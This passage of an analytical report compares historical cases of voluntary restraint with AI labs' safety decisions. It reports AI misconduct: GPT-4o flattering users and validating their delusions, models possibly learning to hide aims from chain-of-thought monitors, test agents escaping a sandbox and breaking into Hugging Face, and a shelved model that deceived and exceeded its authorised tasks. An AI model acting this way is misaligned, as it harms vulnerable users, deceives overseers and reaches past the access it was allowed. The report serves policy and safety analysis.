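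Narrow pledges like these are easier to keep, partly because they rule out less. In 2023, IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. IBM denied that this broke its promise, which covered only "general-purpose" technology. In early 2024, a US Justice Department list showed that the FBI had begun a project with Rekognition. Amazon said that it had not relaxed its pause, and that the pause applied to police departments using face comparison in criminal investigations.

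None of the three companies depended on police customers. Amazon's pledge is evidence that a company can hold back while its competitors do not, but it is weak evidence of how a lab would respond if asked to give up its main product.

### Human embryos, 2015 to the present

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical to change an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting person would pass on to their children. In March 2015, a group of scientists that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, wrote in *Science* urging researchers to strongly discourage any attempt to make such changes in patients. That December, an international summit said that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus. It said research could continue on embryos that would not be implanted.

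He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, secretly broke this norm. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several scientists abroad had known of the plan but had not made it public. Unlike a liquor commercial or a bomb test, the breach became visible only after it was irreversible.

Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. China later changed its criminal law to cover the implantation of edited embryos. In the United States, Congress had already barred the drug regulator from considering such treatments in December 2015, through a clause it must renew with each annual budget. After He defected, other scientists did not follow him as the distillers had followed Seagram. His notoriety and prison sentence gave them little reason to do so.

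By the end of 2025, the 2015 norm faced a commercial challenge from at least three American companies, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, which were working towards edited embryos. Preventive had raised $30 million and said that it would first establish whether the technique could be made safe. None of the three had reported a pregnancy. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies had called for a ten-year moratorium. The 2015 norm called for broad consensus but did not explain how to tell when it existed, so each company could decide for itself that it was time to prepare.

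### What survival depended on

| Restraint | Who held back | What a defector could gain | How visible a breach was | How it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on fission | Physicists in the United States, Britain and other democracies | Credit and research money | Obvious once a journal printed the paper | Failed in 1939, when Joliot published; held from 1940, with war and journal review behind it |
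| Testing nuclear weapons | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | Better weapons | High in the atmosphere, low underground | Collapsed after 34 months; a treaty later banned the easily detected tests |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Biologists worldwide | A few months' lead in discovery | Fairly high, since scientists publish to earn credit | Held for seven months, then gave way to funded guidelines |
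| Broadcasting liquor advertisements | American distillers | Customers of beer, wine and other distillers | Immediate and public | Lasted 60 years on radio and 48 on television; ended after Seagram broke it |
| Selling face recognition | Google, then IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Government contracts and new products | Mixed, because contracts can be confidential | Several pledges lasted, but other companies supplied the technology |
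| Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Scientists worldwide | Fame, and later paying customers | Low until someone announces a birth | One scientist defected in 2018; laws tightened, and companies began preparing |

Having few parties seems to matter less than people often assume. Three governments could not sustain the test moratorium, while biologists in many countries kept the recombinant DNA pause. Restraint held best where a smaller group controlled something everyone needed. A few journals could block physicists' papers, the NIH could withhold biologists' grants, and four television networks could refuse distillers' commercials. Frontier AI has few competitors and depends on a few suppliers of advanced chips, but those suppliers make money by selling more chips.

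Visible breaches help only if somebody acts against them. Seagram could not hide its commercials, and its competitors responded by advertising too. Visibility mattered more for nuclear tests, because each government wanted to know that the other was not gaining an advantage in secret. Visibility also allowed them to turn part of a failed moratorium into a treaty. This suggests that embedded evaluators at AI labs would be more useful for supporting an agreement with penalties than for shaming a lab that has already decided to race.

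The recombinant DNA pause is the best evidence for making a commitment short and clearly defined. Its supporters named the experiments, set an approximate date for a meeting and asked an agency to write rules. The test moratorium also began with a one-year limit, but governments let it continue without a settled agreement, and the pressure to resume testing grew. Amazon, by contrast, extended its one-year pledge without any new law, so an open-ended pause can last if it costs the company little.

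Rules followed fairly directly in three of the six cases, those of nuclear tests, recombinant DNA and embryo editing. The rules did not always come soon enough to preserve the original restraint, and China greatly strengthened its embryo rules only after He Jiankui had broken the norm. But once rules existed, scientists and governments no longer had to rely entirely on each other's goodwill. The distillers had only their own code, which they could repeal by a vote.

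The size of a defector's potential gain fits the outcomes best. Restraint broke down when that gain was large or growing. Joliot had a discovery to claim, the Soviet military wanted to develop missile defences, and the distillers were losing customers. Restraint lasted when those holding back gave up little, as Amazon did, or when publishing would have helped an enemy, as in 1940. This supports the argument from competition, although the distillers' case shows that restraint can take decades to erode.

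Judged by the four questions, the successes are weaker evidence against that argument. The biologists kept their pause until they had met their own condition, but their competitors kept it too, so the case shows that shared restraint is possible. Amazon held back without its competitors, but probably at little cost. Eisenhower's decision in November 1958 comes closer to a voluntary sacrifice that a rival didn't match. But it was unmatched only until the Soviet tests stopped, and the United States had just completed many tests of its own.

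### Forgotten successes and unusual prizes

The six cases are not a random sample, because historians remember a dramatic collapse better than a weapon that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that this makes people too pessimistic about restraint. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima were never carried out.

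Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but warns that many need much more study. The main difficulty is working out why people stopped. People who look back at an abandoned technology often conclude that it would never have worked, even if the decision-makers thought it would and stopped for other reasons. People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook real technical limits. Maas suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early 1900s because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. If engineers drop a project because it is expensive and disappointing, that is little evidence of whether they would drop a profitable one.

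The research organisation AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Berg's first decision would only partly qualify, since the laboratory's own staff might have been infected. The distillers might not qualify if they were trying to avoid a new round of hostile laws. The test matters for AI because a lab needs special restraint to protect strangers at its own expense, but not to protect itself from an accident.

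AI Impacts' *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* draws on three cases of restraint: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, so restraint is possible even when the potential gains are large. But AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists global organisations and large countries as the key actors in geoengineering, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most of that benefit would be spread across the world, whereas an AI lab can charge for its models and keep the revenue, which gives it a much stronger private reason to go ahead.

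Another difference is that AI labs can profit at every stage of development. Each new generation of models brings in money that helps pay for the next, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft would have earned nothing until it flew. Maas found that countries and companies held back more easily when a technology would take many steps to build, had uncertain rewards and offered nothing useful along the way. Restraint was also easier if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. These features are weaker or absent in AI.

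AI also moves faster than most of these fields did. The recombinant DNA pause lasted about 216 days, more than twice the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the strongest open-weight AI model. The NIH took another 17 months to write its guidelines. Biologists could wait because nobody was about to overtake them and a laboratory that resumed late had not missed its chance. An AI lab could lose far more from a pause of the same length.

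Six cases are too few to separate these influences. The recombinant DNA case, for example, combined a short pause, a powerful funder, modest gains from cheating and a danger that proved small, so it is unclear which of them mattered to its success. A field's long-term record is also not enough to predict what one company will do. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict, and more common than people expected at the time, but that the history offers no reliable plan for repeating it with AI.

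## Cases in which AI labs gave up or weakened a safety choice

In May 2021, Google demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could converse on almost any subject, but did not release it to the public. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for the release of an earlier chatbot, and executives had refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded a rival, Character.AI.

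OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The next month, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. But Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings.

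Holding LaMDA back did Google little harm until ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. After that, holding it back put Google's search business at risk. OpenAI had not held back its own chatbot, no law stopped Google from changing its mind, and some of Google's own reviewers thought Bard fell short when it launched. All of this fits the argument from competition. ChatGPT had also given Google new evidence that people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, which was a good reason to worry less about reputation but did not make Bard's answers safer. Because this was a release decision, it is only indirect evidence about training.

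### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team with Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. This was a research budget rather than a decision about how to train a product, but any chips the team used were ones OpenAI could otherwise have used to train its next model.

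Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20%. It received far less in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

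According to one of these people, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or almost nothing until the last. On any reading, the pledge would shrink as a share of OpenAI's resources as the company grew, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. For example, if a lab has 100 chips in the first year and doubles its stock every year, it has 1,500 chip-years to use over four years. Setting aside 20 chips every year would give safety research 80 chip-years, or 5.3% of the total, and setting aside 5 would give it 20 chip-years, or 1.3%.

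When Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Leike's reasons for leaving. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 made similar complaints.

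Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They said it was fine if the company's safety standards delayed releases, and described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models in development than on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open than most commentators to mixing safety researchers with other research staff, but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority.

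That summer, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. OpenAI answered that it was doing so, and that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman said the same on social media in August, as NDTV (2024) reported, but gave no figure for what safety work had received.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, which wrote then that it expected many teams to contribute. But the company had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current products as additional. Counting this other work towards the 20% makes the pledge much easier to keep.

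Giving up a fifth of its chips is a large sacrifice for a lab, OpenAI's main rivals had not publicly promised the same, and nobody could force OpenAI to keep its promise. OpenAI closed the team ten months into a four-year plan. These facts support the argument from competition, but the cause of the team's chip shortage is less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start, which the November dispute cannot explain.

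A change of view about research better explains why OpenAI closed the team than why it refused the team chips while the team still existed. OpenAI's products also needed those chips. In November 2023, the company had paused new ChatGPT subscriptions because it could not keep up with demand. Commercial pressure therefore probably contributed, but there is little sign that OpenAI was reacting to a particular rival.

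### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, in the same week that the Superalignment team lost its leaders. The *Washington Post* later reported that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its testing team told the *Post* that the schedule had been tight and that the company was rethinking how it did this testing. The Decoder (2024) mentions the rushed testing among the concerns surrounding the senators' letter.

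In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing further. Eight people familiar with the process said testing had become less thorough as the company hurried to stay ahead of competitors. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

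OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI had also said it would test specially trained versions of its models to find out how much they could help someone misuse biology, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found that it had reported such tests only for older and weaker models. OpenAI said there was no agreed way to run this kind of test and that it was confident in its methods.

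Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a summary of the model's safety tests about three weeks later, which drew a related complaint. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. A late report keeps outsiders from judging the tests when the model comes out, though it does not mean that the testing was short.

Long testing is expensive, and no law set a minimum length. It is hard to say that OpenAI broke a promise, because its safety framework required tests but did not specify how long they should take. OpenAI says GPT-4o and o3 met its conditions for release. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed competition for the shorter testing, while OpenAI attributed it to better tools, and these explanations could both be true. Automated tests can get through known questions much faster than people can, but they are less useful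 for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for.

### How users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter them

OpenAI missed a problem of that kind two weeks after the *Financial Times* report. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could harm people with poor mental health.

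In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company traced the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. The best understood is a change to the rewards in RL, which worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's software already scored each answer on several measures, such as whether it was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for its models. It then combined the scores, giving some more weight than others.
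2. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people gave in ChatGPT.
3. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new score tended to favour agreeable answers.
4. The additions also weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A modest change in weights can reverse the result. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model could either answer honestly or flatter them.

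| | Main score | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favors the flattering answer once user ratings count for more than a third of the total, so a lab can train a model to flatter without deciding to. OpenAI found the ratings useful in other ways, since users usually give a thumbs-down when something is wrong with an answer. It also suspected that fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations had added to the flattery.

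Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model, rather than harm the model might do to trusting users.

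The updated model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

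Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that signs of trouble had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, and that OpenAI overruled the team after trials showed that users kept coming back.

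OpenAI described a few testers with a vague impression and users who liked the model. The later account instead describes objections from the team whose job was to judge the model's tone, and a decision based on how often people returned. People may return to a product because it helps them or because it flatters them, and a count of visits doesn't show which.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including a teenager, Adam Raine. These cases suggest that the underlying problem was older than the April update and that withdrawing the update did not solve everything. They don't measure the update's effect, since Raine, for example, died two weeks before it.

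Judged by the four questions, the update is weaker evidence for the argument from competition than the harm might suggest. OpenAI could have kept the old version for a few more weeks with little loss, because ChatGPT was already running on it. There is no sign that rivals had a stricter standard. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem, and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI was free to weaken its safeguard, but it restored the earlier version within days, and a mistake explains the training result well.

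OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite warnings because it gave more weight to evidence that users were happy. A company that needs growth has a reason to make that choice even if no rival is about to overtake it. The pressure continued after OpenAI learned about the danger of flattering users. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back within days. In October, according to the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff that competitive pressure had never been greater, and the company set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

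### Rewards that reached the chain of thought

OpenAI chose to use people's ratings as a reward, though it did not foresee the result. In several other cases, a lab's RL rewards acted on the chain of thought, which the lab had mostly meant to leave out of the score. This has happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | How much training was affected | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No published share | Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
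| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of RL episodes | A second technical error, which also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of the attempts it made in training | Some of the models that scored its answers could also read its reasoning |

Anthropic disclosed the largest of these errors in April 2026. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the software that calculated rewards for Mythos Preview had access to the model's chain of thought in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, this software included a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, so the reasoning itself could have raised or lowered the reward.

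Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it might have affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep its thoughts out of what it wrote. In one test, a model has to carry out a hidden side task without revealing it. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not establish that the error caused the increase, and a more capable model might have improved anyway.

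Mythos Preview was also influenced indirectly, because early in its training it learned from text written by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned in the same way from still earlier ones, and Anthropic had given some of these an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models can therefore learn this habit even after a lab stops rewarding it.

Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, though higher than for its previous models. It did not think its errors in training, monitoring and security made the model significantly dangerous, but it accepted that the same level of care would not be enough for more capable models.

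Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* was more critical. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error in Opus 4.6. It guessed that many groups had been building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimated that one person could have noticed the larger error in the 4.6 models in a few hours, and that a process that fairly reliably caught such errors before training would have taken about two weeks of one person's work. Redwood acknowledged that these are an outsider's guesses, but even if they are many times too low, the safeguard would have been a small amount of work for Anthropic.

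Redwood also noted that Anthropic's case for the model's safety did not rely heavily on reading its chain of thought, so protecting the chain of thought had not been a top priority. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, ran it on past training, and found that OpenAI had made the mistake too.

OpenAI investigated whether the error had done any damage and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI compared the scores its grading models gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no clear difference. It also measured how easily a monitor could spot misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and found that this stayed fairly constant during the affected training.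 OpenAI repeated the training of a smaller related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got a similar result, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error had probably done little harm. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention worrying aims, such as a desire for power. A model that rarely mentioned such an aim could learn to stop without visibly changing the average scores.

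A small percentage can matter because frontier training runs are large. Redwood guessed that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were affected, and seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those cases, the unwanted reward would still have affected 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI ran experiments in which more samples were affected than in its released models, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. But it had not tested whether a model would stop mentioning a rare and worrying aim, and the result there might be different.

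Competition is a poor explanation for most of these cases. The safeguard required few resources, by 2026 both labs wanted to keep it, and neither appears to have decided to give it up to save time. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, by contrast, was deliberate. The Opus 4 case is less clear because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted the safeguard. Competition may still have contributed to the errors by leaving staff too little time to check their work, but neither lab's account shows that a deadline was to blame.

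Redwood thinks such errors will become more likely as labs hand more AI development to AI systems, which may miss problems that nobody checks for. It also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because rewarding a model's final answers or training it on text from older models can also change its reasoning, and either may matter more than a small share of accidental grading.

Outsiders know about this mainly because the labs chose to report it. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions and added the answers to its findings, but it did not publish the scale of its RL training, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood wrote that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting what to publish. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its models' reasoning and its rogue agents, and called for independent audits that companies could not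 refuse.

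## Cases in which AI labs held back

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Google also kept LaMDA from the public in 2022. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has since said that the company feared setting off a race, and that by waiting it probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

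*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2022, supports part of this account. It described chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters that hired workers had talked to and rated, so Anthropic had a working assistant more than seven months before ChatGPT came out. The paper does not show whether the assistant was ready for millions of users or why Anthropic held it back.

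Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how much Anthropic would lose by holding back. OpenAI later launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and its success surprised the company's own staff. Anthropic gave up something that turned out to be very valuable, but the decision reveals its priorities only to the extent that it expected the loss.

Waiting also did not put Anthropic behind its competitors at first, because Google was holding back too and OpenAI had not yet released a comparable chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to businesses 104 days later, on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. It opened Claude to the general public in July.

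Anthropic could have released Claude at any time and had announced no condition for doing so. Its later explanation, that the gap had narrowed, is consistent with not wanting to be the first lab to show the public such a model. Once OpenAI had done so, keeping Claude private achieved little. But a lab that only feared falling behind would have released Claude at about the same time, so the timing is equally consistent with competitive pressure. The decision also concerned release rather than training, and Anthropic could use the model throughout.

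Whatever Anthropic lost among consumers, it recovered elsewhere. By the autumn of 2026, its revenue was at least comparable with OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI held back in the summer of 2026 after its models broke out of a test. In a technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. AI agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them with the test.

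| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents getting internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet by a new route |
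| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and announces the incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have Critical hacking ability, and stops work on it that does not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in RL and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
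| 28 August | The large run resumes |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
| September | A research model gets limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models again |
| 1 October | That training resumes |

OpenAI passed up several chances to stop before anyone outside was harmed. It restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over one of its own services, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It adds that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp at the time how much it mattered that the agents were communicating with each other.

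After the breach, OpenAI first made an emergency stop of the kind any company would make. It halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

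The finding about Astra was a separate matter, because Astra had played no part in the breach. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It confirmed that Astra had done so in an announcement on 1 September.

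OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets stricter rules for models rated Critical than for those rated High. OpenAI applied the stricter rules to Astra while it was still uncertain whether the model was Critical, though it could have kept treating Astra as High during the 25 days it spent gathering evidence.

OpenAI's other research and customer products continued during the two-week pause in RL, according to Fortune. In SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, Altman explains the pause by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress," he added.

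### New rules for training

OpenAI used the time to change how it trains models. Before the incident, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier RL runs and its own staff's use of frontier models. It now required monitoring for far more of the work in which models use tools. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

It also changed the training itself. For RL runs on its most capable models, OpenAI began to apply its main alignment methods at more stages of the process:

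- It improved the models that award scores, so that they would detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task.
- It trained models to be more honest about what they had done and what they could do.
- It worked to stop models from earning points by exploiting flaws in the scoring or in the tools they were given.
- It added training on situations in which a model could do harm by interacting with outside systems.

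Some of these choices also improve the product, since customers do not want an agent that lies about having finished a job. Holding back the largest training run until there was better evidence of alignment is harder to explain as product work. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure computing environment first, so other work had to wait longer.

The large run was on hold for at least ten days, from the announcement on 18 August until 28 August. If the hold began no earlier than 20 July, when OpenAI connected the breach to its own models, it lasted at most 39 days.

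Within weeks OpenAI stopped training again. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The story does not identify the paused runs, so the one that had resumed on 28 August may have been among them.

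The second pause is more informative. In June, staff saw agents misbehaving inside the company's network and let the test continue. In September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training over an intrusion it described as limited and contained. The company had evidently become much less tolerant of this kind of behaviour in three months.

The safeguards also stayed in place after the pauses ended. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing frontier models. By 18 November, the company had broadened its August rules and was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

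The August pause is moderately good evidence against the argument from competition, judged by the four questions. OpenAI says the pause was expensive, and no agreement bound rivals to do the same. OpenAI was only partly free to drop it, because California's law requires a lab to follow its own published framework. But the company could have rewritten the framework or taken longer to admit that Astra might be Critical. It kept the largest run on hold until its new requirements were in place, although only OpenAI could judge when they were.

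### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

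OpenAI made this decision under intense competition. It withheld an improved model in October, the same month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 outscored GPT-6 Astra. No law set a minimum standard of alignment. OpenAI also needed growth, and it had already paused its training twice by then.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model. Businesses give agents access to their files and accounts, and an agent that exceeds its authority can do expensive damage. After a summer of break-ins, another incident would have especially hurt OpenAI's reputation. But the company had finished GPT-6.1 and planned to sell it within weeks. If it had cared only about the product, it might have released the model with tighter limits on its access. This makes the episode one of the better examples of restraint, although the decision was about release rather than training, and the model remained available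 inside the company.

It is much harder to say what OpenAI changed in training between the two models. The alignment measures it announced on 18 August were in force more than a month before it shelved GPT-6.1, so they probably do not explain the difference by themselves. But some of that model's training may have taken place before the measures. The move to offline environments fits the dates better, since training resumed there on 1 October, though isolating a model only limits what it can reach during training and does not in itself make it more honest.

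A successor can pass a test that its predecessor failed for several reasons:

1. The lab repeats part of the RL with different rewards.
2. It adds more safety training to the existing model.
3. It goes back to an earlier version, from before the bad behaviour developed, and continues from there.
4. It changes the test or the passing score.

The first three would be safety-motivated training choices, and the fourth would be a retreat. To tell the four apart, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests and a description of how training differed. They cannot test GPT-6.1 themselves because OpenAI never released it. This case is good evidence that OpenAI delayed a product over alignment, but weak evidence about whether it then trained the next one differently.

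OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The gap of about six weeks between a shelved model and its replacement is consistent with this, but it is also an ordinary interval between updates in 2026.

### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken towards them on its own. Amodei called these "first steps" that the company hoped to formalise over time.

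The earliest step was giving outside evaluators access, which Anthropic had promised in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access was meant to be permanent. Anthropic has since begun working with the evaluators. This step takes little time away from research.

In the second case, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. During the wait, staff can use the new model for safety research and the previous model for anything.

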